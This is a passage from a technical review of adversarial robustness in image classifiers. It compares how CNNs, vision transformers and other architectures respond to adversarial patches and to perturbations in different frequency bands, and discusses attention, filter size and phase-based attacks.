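Newer pre-training has not removed the weakness. *Vision Transformers*, the 2025 study of person recognition, tested a ViT-B/16 pre-trained with DINOv3, a recent method for learning from unlabelled images. The attack made it miss 65.2% of people, compared with 66.4% for an older ViT-B/16 pre-trained on labelled ImageNet pictures. However, the adversarial patches started at about 30% of the image area, which is enough to hide much of a person, and the study had no CNN for comparison.

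*The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) reports far lower success rates, 0.71% for ViT-B/16 and 0.67% for Swin-Tiny, and finds both more robust than CNNs. Adding noise to the images raised the success rates to as much as 5.70% and 10.75%, respectively. These figures probably measure how well ready-made adversarial patches transfer, because attacks optimised for a particular network and image succeed much more often.

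Transformers also have an advantage when the defender hides parts of the image. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2021) found in *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* that ViTs still classify mostly masked images well. This improves defences that guarantee the label whatever the adversarial patch contains. With *CertMask* (2025), a masking defence against patches covering 2% of the image, a ViT reached 75.5% robust accuracy and a ResNet at most 68.5%. The ViT was already nearly 3 points more accurate on clean images.

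Another option is to add a median filter that suppresses suspicious regions. With this filter, the transformer in *Filtered-ViT* (Khanal, Faid and Narayan, 2025) kept 46.3% accuracy against four adversarial patches, each covering 1% of the image. Khanal and colleagues used the same type of attack as Gu and colleagues, so a stronger search might lower this figure considerably.

Attention often concentrates on a few tokens even without an attack. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes how ViTs form tokens with unusually large norms in uninformative background areas. Adding spare "register" tokens moves this effect out of the image but does not remove it. Since such networks classify ordinary images well, a token that draws a lot of attention does not by itself cause an error. To cause one, an attacker must also make that token carry harmful information or crowd out information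 the network needs.

### Separating attention from the rest of the design

The most direct test is to change only the attention. Gu and colleagues divided the attention scores by a temperature T above 1 before softmax, which spreads attention more evenly across tokens. At T = 2, a token that scores 10 higher than 195 equally scored tokens gets 43% of the attention weight instead of 99%. This change made DeiT more robust to adversarial patches at several temperatures, with little loss of clean accuracy. The result supports a causal role for attention, but the attack did not target the scores, and an attacker who can raise a score further can undo some of the smoothing.

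MLP-Mixer, another control, cuts the image into the same squares as a ViT but mixes the tokens with weights that stay fixed after training. Its fooling rate was 31.4%, close to ResNet-50's 30.6% and about half of DeiT-small's. One token can influence all the others in a single Mixer layer too, so global reach alone does not seem to explain DeiT-small's higher rate. With self-attention, however, the attacker can also change the mixing weights. The tested Mixer was larger than DeiT-small, which may account for some of the difference, as DeiT-B was also more robust than DeiT-S in Fu and colleagues' tests.

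Restricting attention to small windows, as Swin does, appears to help against token-sized adversarial patches. In *Understanding Robustness of Visual State Space Models for Image Classification*, Du, Li and Xu (2024) ran the Patch-Fool attack on a randomly chosen square. DeiT-S kept 6.6% accuracy and Swin-T kept 40.3%. VMamba-T, which scans the image in sequence and has no attention, kept 50.7%. But Swin and VMamba also differ from DeiT in building their grids in stages, as CNNs do. Du and colleagues also report that some of VMamba's gradients are hard for the attack to estimate, a possible sign of gradient masking.

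The protection from windowed attention did not extend to larger patches. Mingzhen Shao's 48×48 pattern succeeded on 59.5% of images against Swin-B and 6.7% against ViT-B/16. A patch of that size may fill whole attention windows, although this attack also differed in that a single pattern had to work on every image. According to *Corrupting Attention* (2026), the usual capture attacks are specific to global dot-product attention, and deformable attention, which samples a few chosen positions, requires an attack that redirects the sampling.

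Self-attention's best-supported effect is to reduce the work a patch attack takes. On the images they attacked successfully, Gu and colleagues needed an average of 294 steps for DeiT-small and 455 for ResNet-50. For the smaller pair of models, the averages were 65 and 342. The attacker also has less need to find a good position for the patch. It is unsettled whether attention also lowers worst-case accuracy, because Croce and Hein ran their search on released models whose training differed, and Gu and colleagues tested their matched networks only with the weaker attack.

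## Are adversarial perturbations mainly high-frequency?

The third suspected cause of vulnerability is a classifier's reliance on fine detail. Several early defences blurred or compressed each image before classifying it, on the assumption that adversarial perturbations consist mostly of high frequencies. That assumption is roughly true for standard networks trained on CIFAR-10, but results on ImageNet vary with the network and the measurement. On either dataset, an attacker who is allowed a large enough perturbation can usually succeed without high frequencies.

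### Three measurements that can disagree

The most common measurement is the spectrum of an unconstrained perturbation. A researcher runs an ordinary attack, takes the Fourier transform of the perturbation and looks at how its energy (the squared strength of each wave) divides among the frequencies. Another method, which Shao and colleagues used, is to filter a finished perturbation and count the errors that the rest still causes. The third is to confine the attack to one band from the start, so that the search can make the best use of that band. With D for a frequency transform and M for a mask that sets unwanted frequencies to zero, a band-limited attack looks for

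$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\bigl(\theta,\; x + D^{-1}(M\odot D(\delta)),\; y\bigr)$$

The weighted sum w·x from the beginning shows how far the results can differ. Under an ℓ2 limit, the strongest perturbation points along w. If a share p of its energy lies in the low band, filtering out everything else leaves a share p of its effect on the score. But a new attack confined to the low band can use the full ℓ2 limit there and achieve √p of the full effect.

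| Low band's share of the energy | Effect left after filtering | Effect of a new low-band attack |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 71% |
| 10% | 10% | 32% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% |

At a benchmark radius, an ordinary attack on a standard network shifts the scores much further than necessary to change the label. A tenth of that shift may be enough, so a frequency band with only 1% of the perturbation's energy can still support a successful attack.

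*Frame the adversary* (2026) points out that masking frequencies inside PGD, as band-limited attacks do, does not guarantee a solution to the constrained problem. A successful attack shows that the band is vulnerable, but a failed attack does not show that it is robust, because the search may have missed an adversarial perturbation in that band.

### What a spectrum depends on

*Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026) uses a typical procedure. It transforms each colour channel of every successful perturbation into spatial frequencies, averages over all wave directions and divides by the total energy. It then groups the result into octaves, which are frequency bands whose upper limit is twice their lower limit.

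Such choices affect the answer because there are many more high frequencies than low ones. In an image 224 pixels wide and high, only a quarter of the frequencies are below 56 cycles per image in both directions. Random noise with the same expected energy at every frequency therefore has three quarters of its energy in the remaining, higher frequencies. A curve of average energy per frequency would be flat for this noise, while a bar chart of total energy per band would make it look mainly high-frequency.

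The attack method also affects which frequencies a perturbation contains. An ℓ∞ attack usually keeps only the sign of the gradient, which turns a smooth wave into a square one. By the standard formula for a square wave, 19% of its energy lies at three or more times the original frequency, so the perturbation can contain a fair amount of fine detail even when the gradient has none. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) shows the opposite effect with an attack that searches the compressed code of an image generator instead of the pixels. Its perturbations lie mostly near zero frequency, while those of pixel-based attacks spread to higher frequencies.

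How the spectrum is divided can affect which frequencies appear most perturbed. In *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2024) repeatedly split images into low- and high-frequency halves and compared the clean and attacked versions of each part. After one split, the change appeared mainly in the high-frequency half. After three splits, the highest-frequency part ranked third, and one of the two parts that changed more was the upper half of the lowest quarter of the spectrum. They used cosine similarity, which reflects the size of a change relative to what the band already contains, so their results don't directly measure the perturbation's energy.

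### The high-frequency hypothesis

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019) make the best-known argument for the high-frequency view in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*. They split each CIFAR-10 image into low- and high-frequency parts and ran a ResNet-18 on each part. In eight selected examples, the network misclassified the low-frequency part, which looked almost identical to the original, but correctly classified the high-frequency part, in which a person could see almost nothing.

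Wang and colleagues concluded that CNNs learn real patterns in fine image detail that people cannot see, so an attacker can change them unnoticed. Training a network only to predict labels does not favor the patterns that people use. Ilyas and colleagues made a similar argument about fragile but predictive patterns, to which Wang and colleagues added that such patterns lie in the high frequencies.

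They also argued formally that if removing the fine detail from an image changes the network's label, the filtered image is an adversarial example, and the network cannot be both accurate and robust on that image. This holds only if the threat model allows the filtered image. Blurring a sharp edge can change nearby pixels by much more than 8/255, so the argument has little bearing on robustness under the usual ℓ∞ limits.

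In their training experiments, coarse detail was more useful on its own than fine detail. Networks trained on low-frequency images reached 62% to 77% accuracy on ordinary test images, depending on the cut-off. Networks trained on high-frequency images reached 9% to 20%, compared with 10% for guessing. The high-frequency result understates the information in fine detail, because the test images also contained low frequencies, which were missing from those networks' training images. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, filtered the training and test images in the same way, and their ImageNet networks reached over 50% accuracy on high-frequency detail that is nearly invisible to people.

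To test the link with robustness, Wang and colleagues compared the first-layer filters of a standard network with those of an adversarially trained one, which were smoother. Smooth filters respond weakly to high frequencies. They then smoothed the standard network's filters by adding to each weight a multiple of its eight neighbours, without retraining the network. With the strongest smoothing, accuracy under PGD attack at a radius of 0.03 (about 8/255) rose from 0.3% to 8.6%, while clean accuracy fell from 85.6% to 63.1%.

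That is poor support for the hypothesis. An accuracy of 8.6% is still below chance. Tripling the radius to 0.09 lowered it only to 7.8%, which resembles one of the warning signs of gradient masking listed by Athalye and colleagues. Smoothing also lowered the adversarially trained network's accuracy at 0.03, from 40.3% to 33.7%. Wang and colleagues concluded that robust networks tend to have smooth filters but that smooth filters do not always make a network robust.

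### Why removing the high frequencies fails

Yin and colleagues measured the spectrum of PGD perturbations and found that, for a standard network, the energy was spread about evenly over all frequencies. They still describe these perturbations as relatively high-frequency, because natural images have most of their energy in the low frequencies. Much of the apparent dispute over whether perturbations are "high-frequency" is about whether to compare them with an even spectrum or with the spectrum of natural images.

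A blur leaves much of a perturbation in place if the perturbation is spread evenly across frequencies. Yin and colleagues also tested the network's sensitivity to each frequency by adding a single wave of fixed strength to each image and plotting the error rates in a chart called a Fourier heat map. A standard CIFAR-10 network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Yin and colleagues argue that an attacker who searched the low frequencies would therefore find errors easily. This would explain why JPEG compression, which several groups had proposed as a defence, does not withstand worst-case attacks.

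The waves in these tests were much stronger than a typical adversarial perturbation. On ImageNet they had an ℓ2 norm of 15.7, compared with the usual limit of 2. However, they were not optimised for each image, and an attacker can combine many waves. The heat map is good evidence that the network is fragile over most of the spectrum, but it does not show how large a perturbation an attacker would need in each band.

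### CIFAR-10 and ImageNet give different answers

Much of the early evidence came from CIFAR-10. In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) repeated the analysis on three datasets, mostly with ResNet-18. They computed how strongly the network's top score responded to each part of a PGD perturbation, then divided the response into 64 frequencies. They also trained networks on images after randomly removing 90% of the lowest quarter of these frequencies, and tested the networks on ordinary images.

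| Dataset | Strongest response, standard training | After adversarial training | Accuracy lost without most low frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | high frequencies | moves to lower frequencies | about 2% |
| TinyImageNet | low to middle | concentrates further | about 10% |
| ImageNet | low to middle | concentrates further | about 35% |

The last column measures which frequencies a network needs for clean accuracy, not the frequencies at which it is vulnerable, but it follows the same order. Removing nearly all of the highest quarter of frequencies during training made little or no difference to clean accuracy except on CIFAR-10.

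Maiya and colleagues also attacked each frequency separately. On CIFAR-10, attacks worked better at high frequencies on standard networks and at low frequencies on adversarially trained ones. On the other two datasets, whether high or low frequencies worked better did not depend on the kind of network. The sign step in their ℓ∞ attacks leaks some energy into other frequencies, but the pattern was the same under ℓ2 attacks, which do not have this problem. It was also the same in VGG-16.

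Maiya and colleagues shrank the ImageNet and TinyImageNet pictures before training and concluded that image size alone did not cause the difference. Size was a plausible cause because the same pattern, such as the stripes on a cat, could be high-frequency in one dataset and low-frequency in another. A CIFAR-10 image is 32 pixels wide and can hold at most 16 cycles, which would count as a low frequency in a photograph that can hold 112.

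Huang, Lin and colleagues later supported them in *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023). They generated PGD perturbations for standard ResNet-18 networks, then filtered them to keep either a low-frequency block or a high-frequency block of the same size. On CIFAR-10, the high-frequency part did more damage. On CIFAR-100, which has images of the same size but 100 classes, the low-frequency part did more. On Tiny ImageNet, nearly all the damage came from low frequencies.

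The Tiny ImageNet network also shows that frequency reliance depends on how one measures it. When Huang and colleagues removed the upper half of the frequencies in each direction from clean images, its accuracy fell from 60.5% to 18.4%, so it clearly used fine detail. Yet the high-frequency part of the perturbation did little harm. A network can be sensitive to the removal of a pattern it uses but fairly insensitive to the addition of a small amount of a new one.

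### The network's own bias

The frequency content of perturbations depends on more than the dataset. Huang and colleagues trained further networks of the same design on low-pass-filtered versions of the same images. Perturbations against these networks had much more of their energy at low frequencies than perturbations against the networks trained on unfiltered images. On CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, the average perturbation spectrum showed a square outline where the training filter had cut off the higher frequencies. The CIFAR-10 network trained on filtered images was still vulnerable, with accuracy falling from 92.0% on clean images to 0.05% under PGD at 8/255.

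Huang and colleagues infer that an attack with access to the gradients finds whichever frequencies a network is sensitive to. On this view, the perturbation's spectrum describes the directions in which the network is vulnerable. The weighted sum behaves the same way, since its strongest ℓ2 perturbation has exactly the spectrum of its weights.

Networks also differ on the same test images. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Spectral Rectification*, filtered 1,000 ImageNet images and measured how much CLIP's internal representation of each one changed. For clean images, and for images with random noise of up to 4/255, the representation changed gradually as the filter removed more detail. For adversarial images it changed abruptly, even at 1/255, which suggests that those perturbations relied on middle and high frequencies. CLIP differs from the ImageNet networks of Maiya and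 colleagues in both training data and architecture. Architecture may contribute to the different result, since *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) found that attacks on transformers rely on low and middle frequencies even on CIFAR-10.

### How adversarial training changes the spectrum

Adversarial training moves perturbations towards low frequencies in all of these studies. Yin and colleagues found that the spectrum of the perturbations came to resemble that of natural images. Huang and colleagues saw the shift on both CIFAR datasets and on Tiny ImageNet, and *Low-Mid Adversarial Perturbation against Unauthorized Face Recognition System* (2022) reports it for networks trained on full ImageNet.

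The shift can occur without low-frequency attacks becoming stronger. Suppose the weights of a linear classifier have an ℓ2 norm of 0.3 in the low band and 1 in the high band. The low band then holds 8% of the energy of the strongest ℓ2 perturbation. If training reduces the high-band norm to 0.1 without changing the low-band weights, that share rises to 90%, although a low-frequency attack is no stronger than before. On ImageNet and TinyImageNet, Maiya and colleagues found that adversarial training improved robustness across the whole spectrum.

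Adversarial training somewhat reduces robustness at the very lowest frequencies. When Yin and colleagues added random noise from a narrow band around zero frequency to CIFAR-10 images, the standard network made fewer than half as many errors as the adversarially trained one. Fog, which also changes mainly the low frequencies, lowered accuracy to 90.0% for the standard network and 72.6% for the adversarially trained one. The difference in clean accuracy (96.3% against 87.3%) explains only part of this gap.

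Adversarially trained networks also need less fine detail to recognise an image. When Huang and colleagues removed the upper half of the frequencies in each direction, the accuracy of a standard CIFAR-10 network fell from 94.4% to 46.7%, while that of an adversarially trained network fell only from 82.0% to 78.6%.

Low-frequency perturbations are still not a reliable sign that a classifier is robust. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) built a CIFAR-10 classifier on the internal features of a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise step by step. PGD perturbations against this classifier contained little high-frequency energy, much like those against an adversarially trained network. The classifier resisted very small perturbations better than a standard one but needed adversarial training to be competitive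 against larger ones.

### Attacks confined to one band

Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, made the most careful early comparison of frequency bands. They restricted attacks on ImageNet networks to low, middle, high or randomly chosen frequencies, with the same number of frequencies available in each case. At a radius of 16/255, the low-frequency attacks were the most effective of the four against both standard and defended networks, but an unrestricted attack did even better against a standard network.

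The tested defences, leading entries from a 2017 competition, placed a filter or a random transformation in front of an adversarially trained network. They were about as vulnerable to low-frequency attacks as a network with no defence. The winning entry, a trained denoiser, gave no protection beyond that of the network behind it. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the apparent robustness of these systems depended on perturbations being high-frequency.

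On CIFAR-10, restricting the attack to low frequencies only weakened it. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues misclassified 12.9% of clean images. An unrestricted attack on it at 8/255 succeeded on 54.6% of images, compared with 46.4% when the attack used only the lowest quarter of the frequencies and 26.5% when it used only the lowest 1.6%. The lowest quarter was therefore enough for most of the attack's success.

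The budget also affects whether a person would notice the perturbation. Sharma and colleagues found that low-frequency perturbations of 16/255 were visible, while Maiya and colleagues describe low-frequency perturbations on the larger datasets as imperceptible. The second group usually used a limit of 4/255 for those datasets, which probably explains the difference.

Two 2026 tests on vision-language networks seem to contradict each other. On CLIP, Nie and colleagues found that low-frequency attacks needed a radius of about 16/255 to do as much damage as high-frequency attacks at 2/255. At 16/255, the low-frequency attacks left visible wavy patterns. Part of this gap may reflect the size of the bands. One low band they tested ends at 30 cycles and contains less than 6% of the frequencies in an image 224 pixels wide, so the attacker has far fewer frequencies to use than in the comparison by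 Sharma and colleagues.

Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, found almost no difference between frequency bands. They attacked Qwen3-VL-2B, a small model that answers questions about images, using PGD at 8/255 on 400 multiple-choice questions from the SEED-Bench benchmark.

| Frequencies available to PGD | Attack success | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
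| all | 81.25% | 95.25% |
| low only | 79.00% | 95.50% |
| high only | 82.25% | 94.75% |

With 400 questions, differences of one to three points could be due to chance. The high-frequency attack also did slightly better than the unrestricted one, which could have used the same perturbations, so the search cannot have found the best attack every time.

Either band is enough at 8/255, but this does not mean that the model is equally sensitive to both. When an attack changes 95% of the answers, a difference between the bands is hard to detect. CLIP's bands differed most below 4/255, a range that this PGD test did not cover.

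Wani and colleagues also report that random noise changed about half of the model's answers, whether the noise was low-frequency, high-frequency or mixed. In their main experiments with the same model, rotating the image changed only 12%. This suggests that the answers in this test were unstable even without an attack, which would make PGD's success in both bands weaker evidence about frequency than it appears in the table.

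## Why are convolutional networks and transformers sensitive to different frequencies?

The training images partly determine which frequencies an attack exploits, but networks trained on the same images still differ. In most comparisons, perturbations against CNNs have more high-frequency energy than those against vision transformers. Researchers have suggested two architectural reasons for this: the small shared filters of CNNs and the averaging in self-attention. Some measurements contradict this pattern, so it matters how each group attacked its networks and what it measured.

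### Small filters and implicit bias

A large network can fit its training images in many ways, and its architecture influences which one training finds. This influence is called implicit bias. *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples* (Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues, 2020) argues that the implicit bias of CNNs favours high frequencies.

They start from a 2018 theorem by Gunasekar and colleagues about linear networks. These have no activation functions, so all their layers together compute a single weighted sum β·x. If every input feeds every output (a fully connected network), training finds the solution with the smallest Euclidean length of β. If the layers are convolutions with filters as wide as the image, training instead minimises

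$$\lVert\hat\beta\rVert_{2/L}$$

where β̂ is the Fourier transform of β and L is the number of layers. With two layers, this is the sum of the absolute values. Using one frequency with strength 1 and using two frequencies with strength 0.71 each give the same Euclidean length, but the sums are 1 and 1.42. The full-width network therefore prefers to rely on few frequencies, and more layers strengthen the preference.

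The theorem doesn't favour high frequencies over low ones, and it doesn't cover ordinary CNNs, whose filters are only a few pixels wide. Ortega Caro and colleagues extend the argument to these networks using the Fourier uncertainty principle, under which a pattern confined to a small region must span a wide band of frequencies. They conclude that small filters bias a network towards high frequencies.

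They tested this on CIFAR-10 with four kinds of network: fully connected, full-width convolutional, ordinary local convolutional, and "locally connected", which has small filters but learns separate weights at each position. Each network had one or three hidden layers, with or without ReLU. PGD perturbations against the local convolutional networks had the most high-frequency energy, especially with three layers. Perturbations against the locally connected networks had much less, so the effect required both small filters and sharing them across positions.

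In a further test on greyscale CIFAR-10, Ortega Caro and colleagues varied the filter width from 3 pixels to the full 32. The high-frequency share of the learned weights fell as the filters grew, and the differences were larger in deeper networks.

The link between weights and perturbations is weaker. For a linear classifier, the strongest ℓ2 perturbation is proportional to the weights, but the rank correlation between the spectra of the weights and the perturbations was only 0.24 to 0.50. Ortega Caro and colleagues suggest that an attack needs only some of the features to change the label. The sign step in their main ℓ∞ attack also changes the spectrum.

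The journal version, *Translational symmetry in convolutions with localized kernels causes an implicit bias* (Caro, Ju and colleagues, 2024), extends the comparison to five datasets. It uses the half-power frequency, below which half of the energy lies. This frequency was higher for local convolutions than for full-width ones except on MNIST and FashionMNIST, which contain simple greyscale pictures with little useful fine detail.

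### Does the uncertainty principle favour high frequencies?

Two filters of the same width show what the argument leaves out.

| Filter | Response to uniform brightness 1 | Response to alternating +1, −1 | Energy in the lower half of the spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1/3, 1/3, 1/3] | 1 | 1/3 | 92% |
| [−1, 2, −1] | 0 | 4 | 8% |

The responses are absolute values. The first filter passes mostly low frequencies and the second mostly high ones, although each covers three pixels. Reversing the sign of every second weight in any filter reverses its spectrum, so its response to the lowest frequency becomes its response to the highest. Each small filter that favours low frequencies therefore has a counterpart of the same size that favours high frequencies equally strongly, so filter size alone cannot create a preference for either.

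The uncertainty principle implies that a small filter must respond at least slightly to both low and high frequencies. A three-pixel filter can have at most about 95% of its energy in either half of the spectrum, whereas a filter as wide as the image can have practically all of it there.

The published proof claims more than this. For a filter w, a region S of the image and a band Ω of frequencies, it uses the inequality

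$$\frac{\lVert w\rVert_{S^c}}{\lVert w\rVert} + \frac{\lVert \hat w\rVert_{\Omega^c}}{\lVert \hat w\rVert} \ge C$$

where the first term measures how much of the filter lies outside the region and the second how much of its spectrum lies outside the band. Shrinking the filter into S reduces the first term to zero, so the second must be at least C. With Ω as the low band, this guarantees some high-frequency energy. But Ω can equally be the high band, and then the same inequality guarantees some low-frequency energy. It also sets only a minimum. A filter that is already above the minimum can shrink without gaining any high frequencies.

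The step from one layer to several has a separate error. Stacking convolutions multiplies their Fourier transforms frequency by frequency, and the proof correctly uses

$$\lVert a\odot b\rVert_2 \le \lVert a\rVert_2\,\lVert b\rVert_2$$

It then concludes that the low-frequency share of the whole stack is at most the product of the layers' shares. This doesn't follow, because a share is a ratio and the total in its denominator shrinks too. For example, two copies of the averaging filter each have 92% of their energy in the lower half, so the rule would limit the pair to about 85%, but the pair has 99%.

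So depth strengthens whatever frequency preference the layers already have, and the theorem does not establish that small filters favour high frequencies. In the experiments, however, trained local convolutions favour them more than the alternatives do. One possible reason is that full-width filters let a network concentrate on a few frequencies, and the strongest frequencies in photographs are low. Small shared filters can't concentrate in this way, so their response would spread into the higher bands, and their "high-frequency bias" would mostly be the lack of a low-frequency bias.

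### The hidden-signal test

Ortega Caro and colleagues also added a cue to the images and checked which networks learned to use it. For each CIFAR-10 class, they drew one random pattern, kept only a ring of its frequencies, and added the result to every training and test image of that class. The low ring ran from 10% to 20% of the maximum frequency, the middle one from 40% to 50%, and the high one from 80% to 90%. The table gives the test accuracy of linear networks.

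| Network | Layers | No cue | Low cue | Middle cue | High cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-width convolution | 1 | 39.8% | 100% | 41.0% | 41.4% |
| Full-width convolution | 3 | 40.1% | 100% | 39.8% | 41.0% |
| Local convolution | 1 | 41.8% | 100% | 50.0% | 53.6% |
| Local convolution | 3 | 42.5% | 100% | 94.2% | 98.5% |
| Locally connected | 1 | 40.7% | 100% | 44.4% | 46.2% |
| Locally connected | 3 | 42.2% | 100% | 47.4% | 54.7% |

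With three layers, the local convolution used the high-frequency cue almost perfectly, while the full-width convolution hardly used it. Fully connected networks also stayed at about 41%. But with one layer, the local convolution reached only 53.6%, so most of its advantage depends on depth.

Results can be compared only within a column. The low-frequency cue was 1,000 times as strong as the high-frequency one, because low frequencies are stronger in photographs, and it was easy enough for every network to use. The test therefore cannot show whether local convolutions are worse at low frequencies. Local convolutions were also much better with the middle-frequency cue, which fits a broad response at least as well as a specific preference for high frequencies.

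Another version of the test placed the cue at a random 20% of all frequencies. The local linear convolution reached 97.3%, the full-width one 70.3%, and the fully connected network 53.3%. Most of the selected frequencies are middle or high, so this result is also consistent with both interpretations.

### Transformers have lower-frequency perturbations but remain vulnerable

Ortega Caro and colleagues then trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10, cutting the images into squares 2, 4 or 8 pixels wide. They compared the transformers with a ResNet-18 whose training they stopped at a similar accuracy of about 80%. Perturbations against every transformer had more low-frequency energy than those against the ResNet, and perturbations against transformers with larger squares had lower frequencies. Stopping the ResNet early probably reduced the difference between the ResNet and the transformers, because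 in a separate experiment the perturbations against a ResNet-18 moved from low to high frequencies as training went on.

A patchify stem is a convolution, since it applies the same weights to every square. When Ortega Caro and colleagues gave each square its own weights, the perturbations moved to even lower frequencies at all three square sizes. Two of the modified networks were 4 to 5 percentage points less accurate than the originals, but the pair with 4-pixel squares had nearly equal accuracy (80.2% and 80.1%) and showed the same shift. Of the tests discussed here, this one best isolates a single component, and it changes the stem but not self-attention.

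The transformers' weaker high-frequency bias gave them no useful protection against PGD at a radius of 8/255. The attack succeeded on 99.7% to 100% of images for every transformer with an ordinary stem, and on 100% for the ResNet. A smaller radius might reveal a difference. Ortega Caro and colleagues conclude that avoiding convolutions reduces the high-frequency bias but not the overall susceptibility to attack.

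Caro and colleagues found a similar order among released ImageNet models. The half-power frequency of the perturbations was highest for CNNs and lowest for vision transformers. Hybrids of the two were in between, as were networks such as MLP-Mixer, which have neither self-attention nor ordinary convolutions. These models differ in training as well as architecture.

### Filtering a finished perturbation

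Shao and colleagues filtered completed PGD perturbations to try to measure which frequencies cause misclassification. The table shows robust accuracy at two ℓ∞ radii.

| Network | Low frequencies, 0.001 | Low frequencies, 0.01 | High frequencies, 0.001 | High frequencies, 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50-32x4d | 75.0% | 59.0% | 47.7% | 3.3% |
| ConvNeXt-S | 80.3% | 76.4% | 53.1% | 6.8% |
| MLP-Mixer-B/16 | 69.4% | 60.0% | 56.6% | 6.7% |
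| ViT-B/16 | 71.9% | 55.8% | 66.3% | 33.4% |
| ViT-B/16-Res | 83.1% | 79.0% | 62.9% | 7.3% |

Raising the perturbation radius to 0.01 lowered the accuracy of both ResNet50-32x4d and ViT-B/16 by 16 points under the low-frequency part of the perturbation. Under the high-frequency part, it lowered the ResNet's accuracy by 44 points and the transformer's by 33. Shao and colleagues conclude that transformers are more robust to high-frequency perturbations because they learn fewer high-frequency features.

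The low and high columns are hard to compare because the filters keep different shares of the spectrum. The low-pass filter keeps a 32×32 block of a 224×224 spectrum, or 2% of the frequencies, while the high-pass filter keeps a 192×192 block, or 73%. Neither includes waves that are coarse in one direction and fine in the other. If a perturbation's energy were spread evenly, its low-frequency part would have 14% of the original Euclidean length and its high-frequency part 86%. Higher accuracy in the low columns is therefore expected for any network.

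Comparing networks within a column is fairer, but filtering after the attack still biases the comparison. If PGD puts less energy into high frequencies when attacking a transformer, the high-pass filter leaves a weaker perturbation. In that case, the transformer's 33.4% result shows that this attack did not depend on high frequencies alone, and a new attack confined to that band could do far more damage. The unfiltered attack left ViT-B/16 with only 0.9% accuracy at 0.01, so its perturbation worked mainly through a combination of bands or through frequencies that both filters remove.

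The front of the network seems to have a large influence, because ViT-B/16-Res, the hybrid with a ResNet in front, had results similar to a CNN's. A patchify stem is not enough to produce the transformer's pattern, since MLP-Mixer has one and was about as sensitive as ConvNeXt to the high-frequency part. But Mixer was trained on ImageNet alone, so its lack of self-attention is not its only difference from the transformer.

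Shao and colleagues also compared pictures of the features in the first block and found clear lines and edges in CNNs but hardly any in ViT-B/16. To get feature maps of equal size, however, they enlarged the transformer's input from 224 to 1,792 pixels across. Each 16×16 patch then covered only 2×2 of the original pixels, which left the stem little fine detail to detect.

### Is self-attention a low-pass filter?

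According to Caro and colleagues, Park and Kim found in 2022 that self-attention layers can bias a network toward lower frequencies, and that combining them with convolutions leads to a compromise. The basic reason is that self-attention averages tokens. If a token attends equally to all tokens, its output is their average, and any pattern that varies from token to token cancels out. More generally, attention weights are positive and add up to 1, so a value that is the same in every token passes through unchanged. If a network applied the same weights repeatedly, every other pattern would eventually fade. Convolutions can have negative weights, as in [−1, 2, −1], so they can amplify differences between neighbours.

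A single attention layer need not behave like this, because its weights depend on the tokens. Suppose half of the tokens have the value a and the other half −a, in alternation, and set Q, K and V to 1. Each token then attends more to tokens of its own sign, and the output of a token with value a is

$$z = a\,\frac{e^{a^2}-e^{-a^2}}{e^{a^2}+e^{-a^2}} = a\tanh(a^2)$$

With a = 1, the layer keeps 76% of the alternating pattern, and with a = 2 it keeps 99.9%. Equal attention would remove the pattern completely. A transformer also adds each layer's input back to its output, so even a layer that averages all the tokens does not erase the differences between them. Several attention heads with different V matrices can also subtract one average from another.

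Attention also removes frequencies on the grid of tokens, which can differ from the frequencies in the image. Suppose an attacker adds the finest possible stripes, alternating light and dark columns one pixel wide. The stripes look the same inside every patch, so the patchify stem turns them into the same change in every token. That is the lowest possible frequency on the token grid, and attention with equal weights passes it on in full. If the stem responds to a fine pixel pattern, attention can suppress it only when the stem turns it into differences between tokens.

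The available comparisons are consistent with attention playing a limited role. MLP-Mixer also mixes tokens across the whole image, but its mixing weights can be negative, and it was far more sensitive than ViT-B/16 to the high-frequency part of an attack. T2T-ViT-24 kept 58.3% accuracy under the high-frequency part at a radius of 0.001, compared with 49.6% for the smaller T2T-ViT-14, but it is also wider, so its extra attention layers may not be the reason. The stem seems to matter too, since unsharing its weights shifted the spectrum without changing the attention layers, and the more robust CLIP encoder described earlier had low-pass filters in its stem.

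### Attacks on phase

If transformers rely on low frequencies, an attack that finds low-frequency changes easily should work well on them. Kim, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective*, built one by changing the Fourier transform of an image directly. Each wave in the transform has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its light and dark bands fall:

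$$\mathcal F(X) = M\,e^{i\phi}$$

Their attack multiplies the magnitudes M, adds to the phases φ, or adds to the pixels in the usual way. In each case it raises the classifier's loss while penalising the total squared change to the image. To compare the three versions, Kim and colleagues plotted each one's success against the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a logarithmic measure of how close the attacked image is to the original. At 40 decibels, a pixel typically changes by 1% of full brightness.

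The pixel attack was the strongest against ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, and the phase attack was the strongest against two ViTs and Swin-B. When attacks succeeded fairly often, the transformers were at least as robust as the ResNets to pixel attacks, but more vulnerable to changes in phase or magnitude. For perturbations smaller than about 45 to 50 decibels, however, the plain transformers did about as well as the ResNets against phase and magnitude attacks. The main models differed in pre-training data, but Kim and colleagues saw similar trends among models trained only on ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

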